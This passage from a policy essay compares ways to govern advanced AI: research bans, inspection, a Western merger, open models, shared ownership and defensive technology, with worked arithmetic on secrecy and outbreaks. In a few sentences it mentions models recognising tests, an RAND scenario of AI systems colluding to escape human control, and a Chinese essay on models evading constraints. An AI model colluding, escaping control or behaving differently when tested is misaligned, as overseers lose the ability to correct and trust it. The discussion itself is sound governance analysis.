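That margin would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, the 32-year run would take about five months after four years. They would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. They admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. This one would also be difficult to police, because a researcher can test a new idea on a few chips or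 work it out on paper.

Finally, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations after checking its code against a list of permitted techniques. They could then test the model during and after training. Counting operations shows how large a run was but not what the model learned, and tests are less reliable when models can recognise them.

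Existing models are now a problem too. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, and warned that their scheme would work less well if governments delayed. A year later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Inspectors would now have to find out whether a model was being used to answer customers or to design its successor, which might mean reading confidential work.

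In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the main reason to doubt traditional arms control for AI is that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and closely connected. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need unusual facilities that outsiders can recognise. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell military AI from civilian AI would learn a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

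Katzke and Futerman disagree, at least about superintelligence. They think a project to build it would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would have few connections to the rest of the economy, as in past cases where verification worked. That might be true of a secret government project, but in 2026 the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to offices and hospitals, often using the same models, so Vaynman and Volpe's description fits better. Chips that could report how they were being used without revealing anything else would help, but Scher and colleagues think good ones are probably two to five years away.

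Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would use watermarks, separate hardware or special safety rules to make military AI easier to recognise. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if governments bought only from members. Making military AI easier to recognise could reduce misunderstandings between armed forces, but it would not stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead, because labelling a superintelligence would not make it less powerful.

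### Where governments stood in late 2026

International leaders now discuss such dangers openly but have agreed to very little. On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Incident alerts would be useful, but an agreement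 without the two leading countries cannot reassure either of them about what the other is doing.

China's official language on AI risk has changed more than its commitments. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not bind the government, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leading country to slow down. Still, American officials can no longer safely assume that Beijing has never considered the danger. This gives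 negotiators something to discuss, but it also makes China more likely to respond to an attempt to win the race.

### Cheating and delay

The most common objection to any such agreement is that somebody will cheat. Supporters reply that a secret project needs many people, and any of them could expose it. DeepSeek listed 199 authors on its V3 report. If each member of a secret team that size had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project during a year, independently of the others, it would have only about a 14 percent chance of staying secret for that year. Scher and colleagues would encourage reporting by offering informants and their families asylum.

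However, a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chance of exposure could be much lower. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the public but not from the Soviet government, and in a treaty between rivals, the rival is the one who needs to know. But Soviet knowledge of the project did not stop it, and detecting a violation helps only if the other side can respond in time.

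Delay is a problem before and after an agreement. Intelsat's founders took about two years to reach an interim deal, even though they were allies and the United States had already decided to share. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in two years. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transparency and working up to a full ban. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) similarly concludes from the Baruch Plan that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

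A ban lasting decades could also cause deaths by delaying new medicines. Scher and colleagues accept that a ban would sacrifice benefits but argue that even a 10 percent risk of extinction would justify the loss. Their argument is persuasive for anyone who puts the risk near 10 percent and thinks a ban would greatly reduce it. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand, or expects a secret project to succeed anyway, could reasonably reject the ban.

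### Unequal votes and a world tyranny

Small countries would have little say in any of the designs likely to attract the great powers. MacAskill concedes that his list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks nothing fairer may be feasible. Intelsat offers some hope, because the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes after nine years, though controlling communications satellites had not given it the power to ignore the other members. MacAskill would replace his interim treaty within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The United States could refuse to renegotiate long before the five years were over if AGI gave it decisive power. Other countries would have to secure their rights at the start, while the United States still needed their chips and engineers.

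A body strong enough to stop everyone else from building superintelligence might become tyrannical. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. But they argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first and leave it under the control of perhaps one to ten people.

This reply defends a ban better than it defends a joint project. Under a ban, officials could misuse their inspectors but would have no superintelligence to misuse. A successful MAGIC would have one, and no competitor could resist it. Splitting the keys among several governments would help only while those governments disagreed. If they united against the rest of the world, or one leader gained control of enough of them, nobody outside would have comparable AI to stop them with.

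## The case against concentrating it

If a company, a president and a council of governments could all abuse decisive power, choosing a different holder does not remove the danger. Some writers therefore want to stop anyone from gaining such power. They add that even a well-meaning holder would make mistakes that nobody else would be strong enough to correct.

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others' because people want different things. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people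 would use it to repair their own systems.

The lawyer example works because both sides in court do much the same job and a judge enforces the result. Equal tools don't make people safe when attacking is much easier than defending. If everyone in a town had a gun and nobody had a bulletproof vest, they would be equally armed but in great danger.

### Four ways to spread power

Adam Thierer wants to leave AI to competing private companies. In an R Street Institute essay, he opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants the government to own half of each large AI company. Thierer argues that markets find out which ideas work by letting many companies try them, whereas officials who part-owned the companies would have to pick winners. He would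 deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

This approach spreads models, and decisions about them, among several companies. It does not stop one company from pulling ahead, and competition law is slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge did not rule against the company until August 2024. A company that had automated its own research could gain an enormous lead in that time.

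Zuckerberg wants everyone to have access to the models. Meta plans to offer billions of people a free personal AI agent and to sell extra computing by auction. It is also publishing open-weight models again. Fortune (2026) reported that one of these, Muse Glimmer, can run on a personal computer, and that Meta would give developers access to a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2.

Someone who downloads a model can keep using it whatever Meta decides later, but someone whose agent runs on Meta's servers depends on the company. The blog post *The Future is for Everyone Meta* calls such an agent "a terminal to the king's computer". Zuckerberg promises a private mode that would hide people's information even from Meta, but according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), the company's policies currently let it train its AI on nearly every interaction. The blog post also argues that Zuckerberg offers a false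 choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta, when governments could instead require independent audits or make companies pay for the harm they cause.

Zuckerberg does not want to help every country equally, either. He supports American export controls on chips because they slow foreign developers, and he complains that other American restrictions benefit "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). But anyone abroad can download Meta's open models.

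Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to spread the means of defence. His approach is called d/acc, which Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* expands as "decentralized, democratic, defensive acceleration". In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argues that people should speed up the development of technologies that favour defenders over attackers. Mountains helped Switzerland stay independent, and he hopes vaccines, air filters and secure software can give everyone similar protection. He prefers defences that work without a central authority, because a government that protected people by watching everyone would have the kind of power he fears.

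Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would spread ownership by letting people around the world buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI. Each foreign country could hold up to, say, 20 percent. Bostrom thinks that rivals who stood to profit from an American project would have less reason to race against or sabotage it, and that investors everywhere would resist nationalisation. He expects China to continue its own projects anyway, though perhaps with less urgency. In the paper's preamble, he calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold a high level of conviction in it.

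He also argues that shareholding would be fairer to the world than American nationalisation, which would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal stake in a national project, the worldwide coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership today is 0.90 to 0.92.

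This comparison covers share ownership, but control depends more on votes. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, three classes of shares carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company had a million shares, and 1,000 of them carried 1,000 votes each while the rest carried one, those 1,000 shares (0.1% of the total) would have just over half the votes. Bostrom wants voting rights to be widely distributed too, but founders and governments would have strong reasons to keep the shares with the most votes.

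In one version of his proposal, governments would help a single company build a big lead, and the company could buy its competitors. Investors around the world would then share its profits, but its capabilities would stay in one place. If those capabilities were decisive, shareholders would depend on the company to keep obeying courts that could no longer compel it. The version with several companies avoids this problem as long as none of them gets too far ahead.

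### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider how merging Western countries' AGI projects would affect racing, the concentration of power and the security of the models.

A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another. But regulation might restrain them without a merger, and companies also compete to look safer and to expose one another's failings. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The United States might extend its lead by pooling its chips, and so gain time to pause for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

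The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but foreign spies would try harder to break in. A large enough project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several projects combined.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good models at reasonable prices or lose customers, whereas a single project could keep its best models to itself. Fewer outsiders would be in a position to detect a planned coup. The project would also be closer to the president, who could give more attention to one project than to several companies.

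They conclude that a merger is "probably net bad" but stress that they are very uncertain. They think the design of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many researchers give. Someone who thought this risk was much higher, and that a merger would reduce it, might accept more concentrated power in return.

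The encryption discoveries of 2026 support the concern about concentrating power. No company could count on being the only one to know about them, whereas a single government project could have kept such a discovery secret and used it for spying, at least until another country made the same discovery.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who think rising training costs make a merger inevitable. They argue that there is room for two projects if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop. If two companies each spent $100 billion developing AGI and split $250 billion in revenue equally, each would make a profit of $25 billion.

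### RAND's eight scenarios

Writing for RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight possible futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. In four, several developers race closely, and in the other four one leads. The researchers reviewed published work, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with experts.

| Outcome | Several developers | One leading developer |
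|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies adopt AGI quickly and restrict rivals' access to chips | *The New '90s*: the American government controls AI directly, and rivals fall more than a year behind |
| Its adversaries gain power | *Cold War 2*: China reaches rough parity | *Authoritarian Advantage*: China uses AGI for surveillance and spreads its influence abroad |
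| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and extremists all use it | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems work together and escape human control |
| Development stops | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers secretly evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China takes drastic action to avoid falling behind, and war may follow |

Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor, but they describe good and bad futures under both centralised and decentralised development. The two scenarios in which America gains power differ in their assumptions about attack and defence. In the first, defences keep up with attacks, and wide use of AGI helps society protect itself. In the second, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government decides not to let AGI spread.

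The table cannot show whether dispersal is more likely to end well, because the researchers chose scenarios for their impact, not their probability. They also use the categories loosely. They list *The AGI Coup* under one leading developer, although it involves several companies racing one another. AI could also escape control in a world with many developers.

### The danger of arming small groups

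Wide access to AI could also give many more people the means to kill on a large scale. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers this a more likely danger than AI that lets one great power disarm another. He worries most about individuals, terrorist groups and laboratory accidents. Governments have reasons not to use biological weapons, since the victim might retaliate and the disease might spread to their own people. A person who wants to kill at random may not care about either. Fearon writes that if AGI let anyone design, build and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

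Even if only one person in ten million were malicious enough to try, there would be 800 attempts worldwide. If each had a 1 percent chance of success, about eight would succeed.

Bostrom develops a more general version of this argument in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a few ordinary materials. Nobody could have erased the knowledge, and sooner or later people would have used it to destroy cities.

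According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this as a condition in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true. But a dangerous open-weight model would resemble the easily made bomb he imagines in one respect, because nobody could recall every copy.

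The number of developers also affects the risk of losing control of AI. If each of ten projects had an independent 5 percent chance of building an AI that nobody could stop, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one did. Zuckerberg expects competing AI systems to keep one another in check. That might work if the other systems were about as capable as the dangerous one and detected it in time.

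Those who favour dispersal can reply that concentrating dangerous knowledge has not made it safe. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people, although the Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it.

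Designing a weapon is also only part of the work. Fearon notes that producing and delivering a biological weapon on a large scale is difficult, and easier for governments to detect than designing one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its 1993 anthrax attack in Tokyo killed nobody. These obstacles would be less reassuring if AI helped with every stage.

Better defences would limit the damage from an outbreak, whoever caused it. Suppose each infected person infects three others. One case then leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If air filters and masks halved the rate to 1.5, the tenth round would bring about 58. Even imperfect protection can greatly reduce the spread, and this is the best evidence for Buterin's approach. But people have to install the equipment before they need it, and vaccines take time. The international vaccine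 coalition CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new disease. An outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about a millionfold in that time if nothing slowed it.

Developers can also release a dangerous capability in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to software defenders first. In biology, they could start with laboratories whose staff and security they have vetted. Staged release probably gives defenders months, not years, given how quickly open models have caught up in hacking. That is enough time to repair a lot of software but not to fit air filters in most of the world's buildings.

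The alternative in Bostrom's paper is much better policing, and in the worst case surveillance of everyone. He imagines people wearing cameras and microphones around their necks while officials and AI watch for forbidden activity. Suppose such a system watched 8 billion people, caught all 1,000 real plotters among them, and wrongly accused only one innocent person in a thousand each year. It would accuse 8 million innocent people, or 8,000 for every plotter. The people running it would also have extraordinary power over everyone else, which dispersal is meant to prevent.

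Controlling materials would be much less intrusive than watching people. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and their orders. Zuckerberg also expects physical components to be easier to control than knowledge. Governments would still have to cooperate, or a plotter could order from a country with no checks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show how shared risks such as misuse could lead rivals to cooperate on limiting the spread of dangerous AI. Fearon likewise thinks the United States and China may have a common interest in limiting it, but warns that the technology's benefits will make controls extremely difficult.

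### A model that can design a pathogen

Suppose a company discovers before release that its new model could help a biology graduate design a dangerous pathogen.

Under ordinary law, making a biological weapon is already a crime, and the company might have to pay for any harm it helped cause. But a pandemic could easily do $10 trillion of damage, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. A competitor in financial trouble might ignore it. Thierer's approach does allow a rule requiring every developer to test for this danger before release. That would work much better than waiting to sue, but only if officials could also block a release.

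Zuckerberg wants companies to keep reducing biological risks in their models, while governments control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. Companies would also give the government early versions of models during training, so officials might learn of dangers before release. But he sees little historical evidence on how likely an attack is, and proposes to change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Changing strategy at that point could work for a model on Meta's servers, which the company can alter or switch off, but not for an open-weight model, because people would already have copies. The company could instead publish a version with little knowledge of pathogens, though someone with the right data and skills might restore some of that knowledge.

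Under Buterin's approach, defenders would use the model before anyone else, to design vaccines and better ways of detecting disease. But protection that benefits everyone is hard to fund. An office owner who installs air filters pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the office workers would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Governments would probably have to subsidise or require the filters, and the model would have to stay private while builders installed them.

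Spreading ownership would do little by itself, because who owns the shares doesn't change how deadly a pathogen is. Shareholders could vote against releasing a dangerous product, since a pandemic would harm them too. But Bostrom acknowledges that when several companies compete, one may sell what another refuses to. His main safeguard is the host government, which could block the product.

In this case, all four approaches need somebody with authority to keep a few capabilities out of general use. That is a much smaller power than control of all advanced AI. A regulator that can only forbid a release does not get to use the model. It could still abuse its authority, for example by calling a politically inconvenient model dangerous, so the rule should name specific capabilities and let companies appeal to a court.

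### Whether power would stay dispersed

Publishing a model does not give everyone equal use of it. A company with a million chips can run 10,000 times as many copies of an open model as a university with 100. A few American companies account for much of the world's spending on AI data centres, and Meta would own the computers that run most of its personal agents. Zuckerberg's plan includes a fund for towns near the data centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, but the fund would not give those towns control of the machines. Meta has given its independent directors the power to approve safety standards for new models, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

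Open models still spread some power. A hospital doesn't need a million copies of an AI to benefit from it, and more people will be able to afford a given level of skill as its cost falls. But open models are much less useful to someone trying to resist a company that has better models and far more chips.

Zuckerberg recognises that AI able to improve itself could upset the balance of power. He suggests such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If nobody else had its methods, its owner would need only about 1 percent of the world's computing power to match everyone else combined. Any company that refused to let its AI improve itself would fall behind.

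Zuckerberg's remedy is for companies to keep most of their computing power working for people and use the rest for self-improvement. By his own figures, this is not enough. If a company gave self-improvement 20 percent of its chips and these became 100 times as effective, they would outweigh the other 80 percent by 25 to 1. To restore the balance, the company would have to put the same improvements into the models people use, and its competitors would need those improvements too. Zuckerberg hopes that several companies will reach this stage at about the same time.

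Having many AI developers may not prevent one of them from taking control, and competition encourages each to try to build superintelligence first. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to succeed in a very fast intelligence explosion might be able to disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. That project would then be a single ruler nobody had chosen, and it could decide whether to give power back, perhaps by publishing its models.

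Hadshar and Davidson think governments could prevent this. They suggest outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its AI, and cheap public access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader would also have to sell competitors the files of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. If it grew tenfold a year, competitors could buy a model about a year behind the leader's best. If it grew a thousandfold, they would be four months behind. The rule would therefore allow the leader a shorter lead as progress accelerated, which is when the limit would matter most.

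It would also have drawbacks. Every company that bought the files would be another place spies could steal them from. An American law would not bind a leading company in China. A government would also have to start enforcing the law before the leading company became too powerful to punish.

In a January 2025 follow-up to his essay, Buterin suggested building industrial AI chips so that they stop working unless three international bodies all approve their use each week. In a crisis, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, giving people time to prepare. The approval would apply to all the chips or none, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and spare another's. However, manufacturers would have to build in the mechanism years before anyone needed it, and a country with a hidden stock of older chips could overtake the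 others during the pause.
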